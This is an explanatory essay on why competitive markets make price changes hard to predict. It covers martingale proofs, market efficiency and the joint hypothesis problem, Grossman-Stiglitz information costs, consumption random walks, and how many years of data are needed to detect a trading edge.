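# Why Economic and Financial Outcomes Are Hard to Predict When Markets and People Move Toward Equilibrium

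## What does it mean for an equilibrium to erase predictability?

Economic and financial forecasts differ from most others because the people whose behaviour makes up the outcome can read the forecast and act on it. Their actions often remove the pattern on which the forecast relied. Share prices are the standard example. Suppose a share trades at 100 dollars today and everyone who follows it expects it to trade at 110 dollars tomorrow. Nobody wants to sell at 100 and many people want to buy, so buyers raise their offers until the price is close to 110 today. The good news about the company may be real, and the forecast of 110 may turn out to be right, but the rise expected tomorrow has already happened. Nobody then has a reason to expect a further move, apart from the small daily return that investors require for holding shares.

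Economists call the end point of this bidding an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own action, given what the others do. The share was out of equilibrium at 100 dollars because any single trader could gain by buying it, which is no longer possible at 110 dollars.

The argument works only if people can trade in both directions. A trader who expects a share to fall but doesn't own it has to sell short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back at a lower price. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* points out that the usual reasoning treats short selling as no harder than buying. Under the New York Stock Exchange rules it describes, the lender of the share kept the proceeds of the sale and paid no interest on them, so a short seller made money only if the share's total return fell below zero. A sceptic who expected a share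 to return 2 per cent while other shares returned 8 could not profit by selling it short, so optimistic owners could keep its price too high.

### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a number or a probability that someone assigns to an outcome in advance. It depends on the forecaster's information set, which is everything the forecaster knows when making it. A company's treasurer and a newspaper reader have different information sets, so the treasurer may be able to predict a price change that the reader cannot.

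The usual score for a numerical forecast is R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecast accounts for. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the plain average scores 0. The trouble is that a researcher who tries enough rules on old data will find one that fits the accidents in those data. Hence the practice of testing out of sample, on data that the researcher did not use to find or fit the rule. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, gives the standard formula for returns:

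$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_{t+1} - \hat{m}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_{t+1} - \bar{r}_t)^2}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the return over the next period, $\hat{m}_t$ is the forecast made at time $t$, and $\bar{r}_t$ is the average of all returns up to that time. If the squared errors of the forecast add up to 99 and those of the historical average add up to 100, the out-of-sample R-squared is 1 per cent. It is negative when the forecast does worse than the historical average, which can happen even if the forecasting rule fitted past data well.

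### Whose reactions erase a pattern

Traders buy what they expect to rise and sell what they expect to fall, and their orders move the price until the expected change is gone. Opponents in a game also respond to each other's predictable behaviour. A goalkeeper who notices that a penalty taker favours the left will start diving that way, so the kicker does better to choose sides at random with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Similarly, a central bank that sees a slump coming cuts interest rates, and if it judges the cut well, the slump doesn't happen.

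Weather differs from markets in that a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. Weather is hard to forecast because the atmosphere is chaotic. It obeys fixed laws, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so small measurement errors eventually make the forecast useless. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error gives only two more days of useful forecasting, but forecasters keep that gain however many other people have the same instruments. A trader with a better instrument keeps the advantage only until others have it too. Noguer i Alonso argues that forecasters seeking profit destroy predictability in a way that chaos does not.

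### Three things that "unpredictable" can mean

The strongest claim is that nobody could know the outcome, even with complete knowledge of the present. Physicists' usual example is a quantum measurement, under the orthodox interpretation of the theory. Noguer i Alonso argues that share prices do not belong in this class, because every price change has causes, such as a new order or a dealer withdrawing a quote, and forecasters cannot see enough of them. That seems right, but the distinction does not help a trader who cannot see those causes either.

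A more modest claim is that nobody can know more than the price already reflects. Economists call a market efficient when its prices reflect a stated information set, so that trading on that information earns no abnormal return. A market can therefore be efficient with respect to everything in the newspapers but not with respect to a director's private knowledge of unpublished accounts. *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis* (Brown, 2009) reports that studies of insider trading have generally found that people who traded on non-public information made money from it.

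A weaker claim is that nobody can profit after costs. Brown traces this version to the economist Michael Jensen, who wrote in 1978 that traders work information into prices until the gain from acting on a little more of it no longer exceeds the cost. Suppose a rule correctly forecasts that a share will rise by 0.1 per cent, but buying and selling the share costs 0.2 per cent. Nobody can gain by using the forecast, so the pattern stays. This is still an equilibrium under the definition above. Researchers found something similar in the 1960s when they tested "filter rules", which use the pattern of past prices to signal when to buy and sell. The returns were very small and did not cover the cost of the trades.

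For this reason Brown holds that predictability alone does not refute market efficiency. A critic has to produce a trading strategy that would have made money using only what traders knew at the time. Even then, the profit may be a risk premium, the extra expected return that investors require for bearing risk, and competition need not eliminate it.

### From Bachelier to Fama

The claim that speculators can expect no gain predates its proof. Louis Bachelier, a French mathematician, defended a thesis on the theory of speculation at the Sorbonne on 29 March 1900 and built it on the principle that "the expectation of the speculator is zero". Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues (2000), in *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation*, read this as an expectation given past information. On this reading, Bachelier's price is what mathematicians now call a martingale, a quantity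 whose expected next value, given the available information, equals its present value.

Bachelier also derived the same model of prices as the limit of a random walk, a quantity whose successive changes are independent. Independence is a stricter condition than being a martingale. In a martingale, one turbulent week can make another likely, as long as the expected change stays at zero. Independence rules this out, because the size of the last move then carries no information about the next. Treating the two conditions as the same has caused much later confusion.

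Courtault and colleagues found that the thesis did receive attention, despite a legend that everyone ignored it. Henri Poincaré supervised it and recommended it for publication, a 1908 book on applied probability included a chapter on it, and it seems to have partly inspired Andrei Kolmogorov's 1931 work on random processes. Courtault and colleagues treat the zero-expectation principle, however, as an axiom that Bachelier implicitly accepted.

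In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933), the American economist Alfred Cowles tested whether professionals could forecast prices by examining 45 agencies. The sample he presented in Cincinnati at the end of 1932 included 20 fire insurance companies and 16 financial services that picked individual shares, along with 25 publications that forecast the market as a whole. The publications showed no evidence of skill.

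*Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944) followed 11 of the forecasters for longer, in most cases up to 1943. Two readers independently graded how optimistic each forecast was. Cowles then calculated the return from putting everything into shares on a fully optimistic forecast, half on a doubtful one and nothing on a fully pessimistic one, and compared it with the return from always keeping half in shares. On average the forecasters beat this benchmark by 0.2 per cent a year. The best beat it by 6.02 per cent and the worst fell short by 5.62 per cent, but Cowles warned that the best of 11 attempts might look impressive by luck alone. Of the 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were optimistic and 1,085 pessimistic, while the market lost about a third of its value over the period.

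Retellings of Cowles usually stop there, but his 1944 paper also contains evidence that prices were partly predictable. Cowles traced the most successful forecaster's record back to 1903 and found that following its forecasts for 40 years would have earned 3.3 per cent a year more than holding the shares in the Dow Jones industrial average. The forecaster's method was to follow trends, and Cowles had some evidence that trends existed. In a 1937 paper, he and Herbert Jones had found that monthly prices from 1836 to 1935 continued in the same direction 748 times and reversed 450 times, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. Dimand and Veloce note in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* that later writers cited this count as proof that price changes are random.

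The count needs discounting, though, because Cowles admitted to choosing the one-month interval with hindsight. And if the monthly figures are averages of prices within each month, they exaggerate trends. Even when a price follows a random walk, the change in its monthly average has the same sign as the previous change about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent in Cowles's count.

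In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall came closer to the modern view by studying weekly changes in share and futures prices. In a passage that Brown quotes, Kendall wrote that the series wandered as if "once a week the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price. Many economists and investors disliked the result because it seemed to leave no room for human decisions. But the example of the share that traders bid up from 100 to 110 dollars suggests that price changes can look random because people have already acted on everything they could foresee. In 1965 the economist Paul Samuelson turned that intuition into a theorem.

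In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Eugene Fama (1965) of the University of Chicago divided the random walk theory into two hypotheses, that successive price changes are independent and that they follow some probability distribution. By 1970 he was arguing instead that prices fully reflect available information. Fama does not accept that this amounts to a random walk. When an interviewer suggested that efficient prices should roughly follow one, he answered "False" (Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*).

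Fama's reason is what he calls the joint hypothesis problem. If investors demand 8 per cent a year for holding a risky share, its price will drift upwards predictably even in a perfectly efficient market. A researcher therefore needs a model of normal returns before calling any return abnormal. Every test of efficiency also tests that model, so a failed test may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong.

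### Predicting an event and predicting a price change

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea a new name in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*. Yudkowsky (2009) was arguing against people who had claimed that house prices would keep rising because they always had. Induction, or expecting a past pattern to continue, works for falling apples, but Yudkowsky argued that in a market, buyers who believe in the pattern bid prices up until they are high enough to fall.

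The essay uses the example of a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads on all nine flips. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two, which gives ten-elevenths for the next flip. Yudkowsky wrote that in finance, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty by then if everyone else saw the coin too. According to a postscript, this was a humorous exaggeration. A commenter called behemoth objected that onlookers' beliefs do not change the coin. The price of a contract that pays one dollar if the coin lands heads does depend on those beliefs, and should be about 91 cents. A buyer at that price can be nearly sure of heads and still expect no profit.

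The expected change in the contract's price is also zero. Suppose the contract pays out on the eleventh flip and the tenth is about to happen. Heads would raise the estimate to eleven-twelfths and the price from 90.9 to 91.7 cents, while tails would lower them to ten-twelfths and 83.3 cents. The holder has ten chances in eleven of gaining about 0.76 cents and one chance in eleven of losing about 7.6, so the expected gain and loss cancel exactly. The flip and even the direction of the price are therefore predictable, although the average price change is zero.

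Behemoth summed this up by saying that future events can be predictable but future prices cannot. The claim about prices is a little too strong, because today's price is usually a good forecast of tomorrow's. A model can therefore look very accurate on a chart of price levels while explaining none of the price changes, which are what traders profit from.

The distinction between events and price changes also helps in assessing the boldest line in Yudkowsky's essay, "Whatever is believed in, stops being real." One of its examples is mortgage defaults. Yudkowsky argued that if investors believe defaults are uncorrelated, they will buy pools of mortgages until interest rates fall, more loans fail and the failures start to come together. But defaults are events, and a commenter called Vilhelm_S replied that belief alone does not make borrowers default at the same time; the models of correlation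 had been wrong from the start. Another commenter, Cyan2, pointed out that firms that lose money on mortgage securities employ people who have mortgages, so a bad bet can lead to further defaults. Neither offered data, but their disagreement is about whether investors' trades can cause defaults. Trading can change an event only if there is some causal route from the trade to the event, which is plausible in the mortgage market but absent in the case of the coin.

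Patterns can also fade outside markets when people exploit them. An anonymous commenter compared markets to antibiotics, where doctors exploit a weakness in a bacterium and resistant strains make that weakness rarer. How long such a pattern lasts depends on which side adapts faster. Other patterns survive even when everyone knows them. The commenter dankane gave the example of two shares of Google stock, whose prices move together almost perfectly. Publishing that fact will not change it, because nobody can make money by acting on it.

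## Why should a competitive price change unpredictably?

In the example of the coin contract, the expected gain and the expected loss cancelled exactly. Samuelson (1965), in *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, showed that this happens whenever a price equals the expected value of a later payoff. The proof is short. Let $X$ be the payoff and let $I_t$ be everything that traders know today. Suppose competition has pushed today's price to the expected payoff:

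$$p_t = E[X \mid I_t]$$

Tomorrow traders will know more, and the price will be $p_{t+1} = E[X \mid I_{t+1}]$. Today's expectation of tomorrow's price is therefore

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[E[X \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\big] = E[X \mid I_t] = p_t$$

The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations, under which a trader's estimate today equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates the trader might hold tomorrow. This holds because a trader who expected tomorrow's news to raise the estimate would already have a reason to raise it. The law requires only that traders don't forget what they knew.

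For the coin, Laplace's rule follows from a uniform prior, meaning that traders begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, it makes the contract worth $p = (h+1)/(n+2)$ dollars. Another head raises the price by $(1-p)/(n+3)$ and a tail lowers it by $p/(n+3)$. Heads has probability $p$, so the expected change is

$$p \cdot \frac{1-p}{n+3} - (1-p) \cdot \frac{p}{n+3} = 0$$

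This holds for any history of tosses, however likely heads has become.

What the contract pays out on can also be highly predictable. Suppose wheat normally costs 100 dollars a tonne, a poor harvest has raised the price to 116, and such gaps usually halve each month. Everyone can forecast prices of about 108, 104 and 102 over the next three months. Traders can't remove this decline, because nobody can bring wheat back from the next harvest and sell it today. But leaving risk aside, a futures contract that fixes a price now for delivery in three months should trade at 102 dollars. Without further news, the contract will still trade at 102 next month and the month after.

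Econlib's *Here's the Economist* (2018) applied this reasoning to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's puzzle about why a falling market still has buyers. Bond prices had been dropping since January of that year. The post pointed out that a "falling market" can mean one that has fallen or one that will fall. If prices are martingales, a past fall gives buyers no reason to expect another.

### Why the changes need not be independent

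Samuelson proved that successive price changes are uncorrelated, but added that they might not be completely independent. The coin contract is a martingale but not a random walk, because the possible sizes of its next rise or fall depend on the earlier tosses. Before the first toss it is worth 50 cents, and that toss will move it up or down by 16.7 cents. After nine heads, the next toss will raise it by 0.76 cents or lower it by 7.6. A trader who knows the history can therefore forecast that the next move will be smaller than the first, and that a fall would be ten times as large as a rise.

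Noguer i Alonso writes the general case for returns as $r_{t+1} = \sigma_t \epsilon_{t+1}$, where $\sigma_t$ is a scale that traders know today and $\epsilon_{t+1}$ is a surprise with an expected value of zero. The expected return is therefore zero on every date, even when traders know that a turbulent period lies ahead. So a test that shows only that returns are not independent is not evidence against Samuelson's theorem.

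### Shares that pay dividends

A share has no single payoff date. Samuelson (1973), in *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly*, dealt with this by treating each future dividend as a separate payoff and adding up their values. If investors require a constant return $r$, the price is

$$p_t = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[D_{t+j} \mid I_t]}{(1+r)^j}$$

where $D_{t+j}$ is the dividend $j$ periods from now. Applying the 1965 argument to each term gives

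$$E[p_{t+1} + D_{t+1} \mid I_t] = (1+r)\,p_t$$

A share's price can change predictably when the share pays dividends. Consider a company that will pay 10 dollars a share in one year, 10 dollars in two years, and then close. At a required return of 5 per cent, the share is worth 18.59 dollars today and 9.52 just after the first payment. Everyone can foresee that fall of about 9 dollars. But the holder will also have received 10 dollars, so the total return is 5 per cent, and only departures from that return are unpredictable.

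### Whose expectation does the price equal?

The proof assumes that traders share one information set and one view of the odds. If nobody in the market can see the coin tosses, the contract stays at 50 cents through ten tosses, and its expected change, given what the traders know, is always zero. Someone who has secretly watched nine heads would value it at 91 cents and could expect to gain 41 cents by buying it. Unpredictable prices can therefore be badly wrong. They don't guarantee the ideal described in Fama's 1970 review, *Efficient Capital Markets*, of a market whose prices "provide accurate signals for resource allocation".

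Samuelson's 1973 paper allows that investors with better information or methods could earn above-average gains. Noguer i Alonso illustrates this with Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which a dealer sees only the total of all orders, some from an insider and some from people trading for unrelated reasons. The dealer sets the price at the share's expected value given that total. The next price change is then unpredictable for the dealer but not for the insider, who knows what the share is worth.

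When people start from the same beliefs but learn different things, an offer to trade reveals information. A buyer who wants the contract at 91 cents should ask why the owner is willing to sell. In 1982 the economist Jean Tirole built on David Kreps's proof that purely speculative trade is impossible among such people. Real markets have plenty of trade, so some traders must have other motives, such as needing cash, or must have started with different beliefs about the odds.

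If traders disagree, the price can't equal everyone's expectation. Pesaran (2010), in *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, argues that a market can still be efficient if individual errors are largely unrelated, because they then cancel out. In periods of euphoria or gloom, many people make the same error at once, and prices can move far from efficient levels. Pesaran adds that a trader who thinks prices are too high may still expect them to rise further. If enough traders act on that expectation, they can sustain a bubble that most of them recognise.

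The proof also leaves out trading costs, which let price patterns persist when they are too small to trade on profitably. The cost of gathering information is a more serious problem for the theory, because nobody would pay for information that prices already fully reflected.

### Predictable returns that nobody wants to exploit

The remaining assumption is that the required return stays constant. If investors require a 5 per cent return and dividends follow a random walk, the share price should always be 20 times the dividend. Pesaran notes that the actual ratio varies widely and drifts back towards its average so slowly that statistical tests generally can't establish that it returns at all.

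Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, worked out what happens when people care about when their money arrives. In his model, identical consumers own shares in productive units whose output varies randomly and can't be stored. In equilibrium they hold all the shares and consume all the output, and prices must make them content to do so:

$$U'(c_t)\,p_t = \beta\,E\big[U'(c_{t+1})\,(p_{t+1} + y_{t+1}) \mid I_t\big]$$

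Here $U'(c_t)$ is marginal utility (the satisfaction from consuming one more unit today), $y_{t+1}$ is the output a share will pay next period, and $\beta$ is the weight people give to next period's satisfaction. The left side is the satisfaction a buyer gives up to get a share, and the right side is the satisfaction the buyer expects to get back. If marginal utility is constant, it cancels out and the price is the expected discounted value of future dividends, as in Samuelson's 1973 paper.

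Suppose, however, that an orchard share pays 12 or 8 baskets of fruit each year with equal probability, whatever happened the year before. Each person owns one share, utility is the logarithm of consumption and $\beta$ is 0.95. Lucas's equation then gives a price of 19 times the latest harvest, or 228 baskets after a good year and 152 after a bad one. The share's expected value next year, including that year's harvest, is 200 baskets in either case. Everyone therefore expects to lose 12 per cent on a share after a good harvest and to gain 32 per cent after a bad one.

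Nobody can do better by acting on this forecast. Selling a share after a good harvest brings in fruit when the seller already has plenty, and buying one after a bad harvest means eating even less. This difference in scarcity causes most of the swing in returns. A riskless promise of fruit next year would return about minus 16 per cent after a good harvest and plus 26 per cent after a bad one. The share returns 4 or 5 percentage points more, which is a risk premium for paying out least when fruit is scarcest.

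The predictability disappears once each payoff is multiplied by marginal utility, which here is one divided by the harvest. Today's price is then worth 19 whether the harvest is 12 (228/12) or 8 (152/8). Next year's price and harvest together will be worth 20 in either case (240/12 or 160/8), and 95 per cent of 20 is 19. Real economies can store goods and have steadier output, so their swings should be far smaller, but the martingale is still the series weighted by marginal utility, and the price itself need not be one. Lucas credited Stephen LeRoy with reaching this conclusion earlier, and also concluded that testing whether prices are martingales does not by itself settle whether a market is efficient.

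### Why a failed test has two explanations

Fama's joint hypothesis problem arises whenever a researcher measures alpha, the expected return beyond fair compensation for risk. If a strategy earns 9 per cent a year and the risk model implies a fair return of 6 per cent, its alpha is 3 per cent, but a model that implies 9 per cent would make it zero. The problem can be serious, as it is for the average return on American shares.

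In the standard model, investors demand a premium for shares because shares tend to do badly when consumption is low. Pesaran puts the model's premium at under 1 per cent a year, given historical consumption and a plausible coefficient of risk aversion (between 1 and 3). Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott found in 1985 that the actual premium averaged 6.18 per cent from 1889 to 1978. The model would need a coefficient of 30 or 40 to match that figure. Shares may have been too cheap for nearly a century, or the model may measure risk badly. Most attempts to explain the gap have changed the model, for example by allowing for rare disasters, but the return data alone don't show that the model was wrong rather than the prices.

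A longer price history improves an estimate of an asset's expected return only slowly. Noguer i Alonso gives a formula for how many years of data a researcher needs to detect that the expected return exceeds the riskless rate. The number depends on the asset's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. If the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.33, the researcher needs about 72 years of data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the premium at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Using daily prices doesn't reduce that number, because the precision of an estimated average return depends on how many years the data cover.

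Some of the apparent predictability of returns may also come from how the data were compiled. Pesaran reports that the previous 12 monthly returns explain 15 per cent of the variation in monthly excess returns (those above the riskless rate) on the S&P 500 index from 1872 to 2009. He treats this as evidence against a market of investors indifferent to risk. But the series, compiled by Robert Shiller, uses the average of daily prices within each month, which creates the same false trends that inflated Cowles's count. Averaging a random walk would by itself produce an R-squared of about 7 per cent. Investors also could not have traded at those average prices, so the 15 per cent overstates what they could have predicted.

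In his second review, in 1991, Fama wrote that "market efficiency per se is not testable". Pesaran agrees but points out that almost every area of empirical economics tests joint hypotheses. The joint-hypothesis problem is also much smaller over short periods. A risk premium of 6 per cent a year is about 0.02 per cent per trading day, so no reasonable model of risk will explain a share that reliably rises by 2 per cent on the day after good news. Two assets with identical payoffs should cost the same under any model of risk, provided people can trade both freely.

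### Ruling out free money is a weaker condition

Arbitrage in the strict sense means starting with nothing, facing no possibility of loss and having some chance of a gain. Suppose that after nine heads, one contract pays a dollar if the next toss is heads and another pays a dollar if it is tails. If they cost 70 and 25 cents, anyone can buy both for 95 cents and be certain of receiving a dollar. If they cost 70 and 30 cents, buying both costs a dollar and gains nothing. The heads contract is still a bargain at 70 cents because its expected payoff is 91 cents, but buying it isn't arbitrage because the buyer might lose the 70 cents.

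A market has no arbitrage exactly when some set of probabilities makes every discounted price a martingale, though in continuous time the theorem needs more technical conditions. These "risk-neutral" probabilities are not forecasts and need not match the real ones. At prices of 70 cents for heads and 30 cents for tails, the risk-neutral probabilities are 70 and 30 per cent, while the real chance of heads is 91 per cent. A bank can use risk-neutral probabilities to price a complicated derivative consistently with simpler assets.

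Noguer i Alonso therefore separates four claims that people often run together:

- No strategy makes money from nothing without risk.
- Discounted prices are martingales under some set of risk-neutral probabilities.
- Given a stated information set and a model of risk, expected abnormal returns are zero.
- No signal remains profitable after trading costs, borrowing fees, the trader's own effect on the price and limits on capital.

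The theorem links the first two claims, while the others need evidence about a particular market at a particular time. Noguer i Alonso blurs this useful distinction elsewhere in the essay by calling any predictable gain unrelated to priced risk an arbitrage. The 70-cent contract is a counterexample. Traders would probably bid its price up, because a small stake in each of many such bets is nearly safe, but that depends on their behavior and capital.

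### Household spending follows the same mathematics

Samuelson's argument also applies where nobody is trading against anyone else. Hall (1978), in *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis*, considered a household that plans its spending over a lifetime and can save or borrow at a constant interest rate $r$. If $\delta$ is the rate at which it discounts future satisfaction, the best plan satisfies

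$$u'(c_t) = \frac{1+r}{1+\delta}\,E[u'(c_{t+1}) \mid I_t]$$

If $r$ equals $\delta$, interest exactly offsets impatience. If utility is also quadratic, marginal utility is a linear function of spending, and the equation reduces to $E[c_{t+1} \mid I_t] = c_t$, so spending is a martingale.

The lecture notes *The Consumption Random Walk and the Permanent Income Hypothesis* calculate how different kinds of income affect spending. At 4 per cent interest, a single windfall of 1,000 dollars raises yearly spending by about 38 dollars, while a permanent raise of 1,000 dollars a year raises it by the full 1,000. By the same formula, a worker who learns today that a permanent raise of the same size will start next year immediately spends about 962 dollars a year more. Their spending doesn't change when the raise arrives, because they already expected it.

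Hall could test this without a model of how income behaves, by checking whether anything known last quarter predicted the change in spending. In *Consumption*, a later survey, Hall (1987) recalled that past income had little predictive power in his original test but recent share prices had some, so the strict hypothesis failed. He concluded from the following decade of research that consumption is fairly close to a random walk, though formal tests reject the random-walk hypothesis. *A Reappraisal of Recent Tests of the Permanent Income Hypothesis* reexamined Hall's data and found that the logarithm of consumption fits a random walk better than its level does, but that past income growth predicted consumption growth.

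Mankiw and Campbell (1990), in *Permanent Income, Current Income, and Consumption*, measured how far Americans depart from Hall's model. They assumed that some income goes to people who spend whatever they currently receive and the rest goes to people who plan ahead. The first group's share determines how much spending rises when income grows predictably. If everyone planned as Hall assumed, spending would not respond to predictable income growth. They estimated the first group's share at about 50 per cent and found that changes in interest rates or the averaging of data over time could not easily explain this result.

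Debortoli and Galí (2025), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Consumption*, repeated the exercise with quarterly data from 1976 to 2019 and got 36 per cent. The standard error is 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with values from about 13 to 60 per cent, including the older estimate. Studies that follow individual families tend to find lower figures. Hall's survey cites his own study with Frederic Mishkin, in which about 20 per cent of American families' consumption followed current income, and one by Fumio Hayashi, in which 15 per cent of Japanese households could not borrow as much as they wanted.

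Havranek and Sokolova (2020), in *Do Consumers Really Follow a Rule of Thumb?*, pooled about three thousand estimates from 144 studies. They found that economy-wide data and journals' preference for striking results both push the estimates up. After correcting for these biases, they found little evidence against Hall's model among households with plenty of cash or easily sold assets. The exceptions are mostly people short of both. A family that expects a raise next year but can't borrow has to wait for the money, so its spending rises on a predictable date.

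## How much predictability must survive to reward those who remove it?

Prices become hard to predict only because people work to predict them. An analyst may spend weeks studying a company's accounts, hoping to buy its shares before others see what they are worth. If the price already reflected everything in the accounts, that work would earn nothing. But if all analysts stopped reading the accounts, the price would reflect nothing in them, and anyone who read them could profit. Farmer and Skouras, in *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, credit this paradox to the economist Milton Friedman. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modeled it to show how much information must stay out of the price.

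### A market in which research only just pays

The model has a safe asset and a risky share. The share's payoff at the end of the period is

$$u = \theta + \varepsilon$$

Anyone can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. In the analyst's case, $\theta$ is what the accounts imply and $\varepsilon$ is whatever happens to the company afterwards. Traders start out identical, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them pay. They all dislike risk to the same degree, which the coefficient $a$ measures. An informed trader wants to hold

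$$X_I = \frac{\theta - RP}{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

shares, where $P$ is the price, $R$ is what a dollar in the safe asset pays back, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$. Good news about $\theta$ therefore makes informed traders buy, which raises the price.

Uninformed traders see only the price, but they have watched the market long enough to know how prices and payoffs go together. They treat a high price as a sign that the informed have learned something good. They can't be sure, because the number of shares on offer, $x$, also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the payoff. When the price drops, the accounts may look bad, or a pension fund may have needed cash. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that observing the price is equivalent to observing

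$$w = \theta - \frac{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}\,(x - E[x])$$

which is $\theta$ blurred by the random supply. The blur shrinks as more traders become informed.

Farmer and Skouras describe a real source of such noise. Mutual funds try to keep a fixed share of their money in each company, so they sell shares that have risen and buy shares that have fallen. Their orders move prices for reasons unrelated to value. The prices later tend to move back, and other traders profit from those reversals.

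As more people pay for information, the price gives more of it away and the advantage of paying shrinks. The process stops when informed and uninformed traders do equally well, counting the cost. In the model this happens when

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid P)}{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \theta)} = e^{2ac}$$

The numerator is the variance that remains for a trader who knows only the price, and the denominator is the variance that remains for one who has bought the information. The cost of information, $c$, is measured in end-of-period money. If information costs 5,000 dollars and each trader's risk tolerance, $1/a$, is 100,000 dollars, then $ac$ is 0.05 and the uninformed face about 10.5 per cent more variance than the informed.

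The price reveals a smaller share of what informed traders know when research can explain less of the payoff. Rearranging the model's equations gives the share of the variance of $\theta$ that the price fails to reveal as $(e^{2ac}-1)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_\theta^2$. If research can explain half the variance of the payoff, the price reveals about 89 per cent of what the informed know. If research can explain only a fifth, the price reveals about 58 per cent. To be worth buying, information must reduce risk by the same proportion in both cases, and that reduction is a larger share of what can be learned when there is less to learn.

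In this model, more noise in the supply does not make the price less informative as long as some traders remain uninformed. Doubling the standard deviation of the supply makes research more profitable, so twice as many traders pay for it, and their extra trading exactly cancels the added noise. Cheaper research does make the price more informative. Halving its cost, $c$, in the example cuts the gap in variance from 10.5 to 5.1 per cent.

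Without noise, the model has no equilibrium if information is worth its cost when nobody else has it. Once anyone has paid for the information, everybody can infer $\theta$ from the price, so each informed trader would do better to stop paying. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing about $\theta$, and each trader would do better to start. Grossman and Stiglitz also found that trading dwindles as the noise shrinks, so a market that is costly to run would close before the noise disappeared.

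Grossman and Stiglitz could prove these results only for one kind of attitude to risk and for normally distributed payoffs, and nobody can measure $a$ and $c$ well enough to test the 10.5 per cent figure. Their argument does not refute Jensen's version of market efficiency, in which traders stop gathering information when more of it would not repay its cost. Informed traders earn more than uninformed traders before paying for research, but are no better off after paying for it. Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted "to redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it".

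### How long does it take to be sure of a pattern?

The traders in that model already know how prices and payoffs are related. Real traders have to learn it from a limited record full of lucky and unlucky results. Suppose a strategy earns an average of $\mu$ a year above the riskless rate, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $T$ years, the standard error of the measured average is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore roughly

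$$t \approx \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = S\sqrt{T}$$

where $S$ is the annual Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they dismiss luck as the explanation, which takes $(2/S)^2$ years. Even then, a strategy with an expected t-statistic of 2 has only about an even chance of reaching it. Noguer i Alonso's stricter formula asks for an 80 per cent chance of passing the test.

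| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80 per cent chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 785 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

These figures assume that the trader chose one strategy in advance. Farmer (2000) warns in *Market force, ecology and evolution* that a trader who tries 20 random strategies on four years of data has a good chance of finding one that looks profitable by two standard deviations. For independent strategies, the chance is about 37 per cent, and it exceeds 50 per cent with 31 strategies. A trader who has tried many strategies therefore needs stronger evidence, and raising the required t-statistic from 2 to 3 makes the wait 2.25 times as long.

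Finding a pattern is also not enough to remove it, because somebody has to invest money in trading on it. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, imagine a new mortgage security that sells too cheaply because nobody has seen one before. If buying it has a Sharpe ratio of 1, a trader needs four years of prices to notice the bargain and another four years of live trading to persuade outside investors. As their money arrives, the bargain shrinks and becomes harder to detect. If the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.5, the next trader needs 16 years of data instead of four. Farmer calculates that a fund relying on its own profits and growing at 25 per cent a year would take about 30 years to turn a million dollars into a billion.

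Traders face these long waits when they know a pattern only from past returns, but they can sometimes use other information. Farmer and Geanakoplos note that a trader might find old records of individual loans and use them to value the security. Traders also don't need four years of data to see that two claims on the same payment have different prices. One trading signal from a firm where Farmer had worked slowly lost most of its forecasting power between 1975 and 1998 but remained profitable.

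Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market of value investors, trend followers and noise traders. A strategy's average return fell as more wealth followed it. Without luck, the market would usually have drifted to a point where all three groups earned about 2.05 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for holding the share. With luck included, the division of wealth was often more than 20 per cent away from that point after 200 simulated years. The market approached its long-run state at about the same speed whether money followed past profits at a tenth of the normal rate or three times that rate, but changing the volatility of the noise traders' demand had a substantial effect. This suggests that progress was slow mainly because good strategies were hard to tell from lucky ones. But the simulated traders follow fixed rules and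 never do research, so their slow progress is weak evidence about how long real firms would take.

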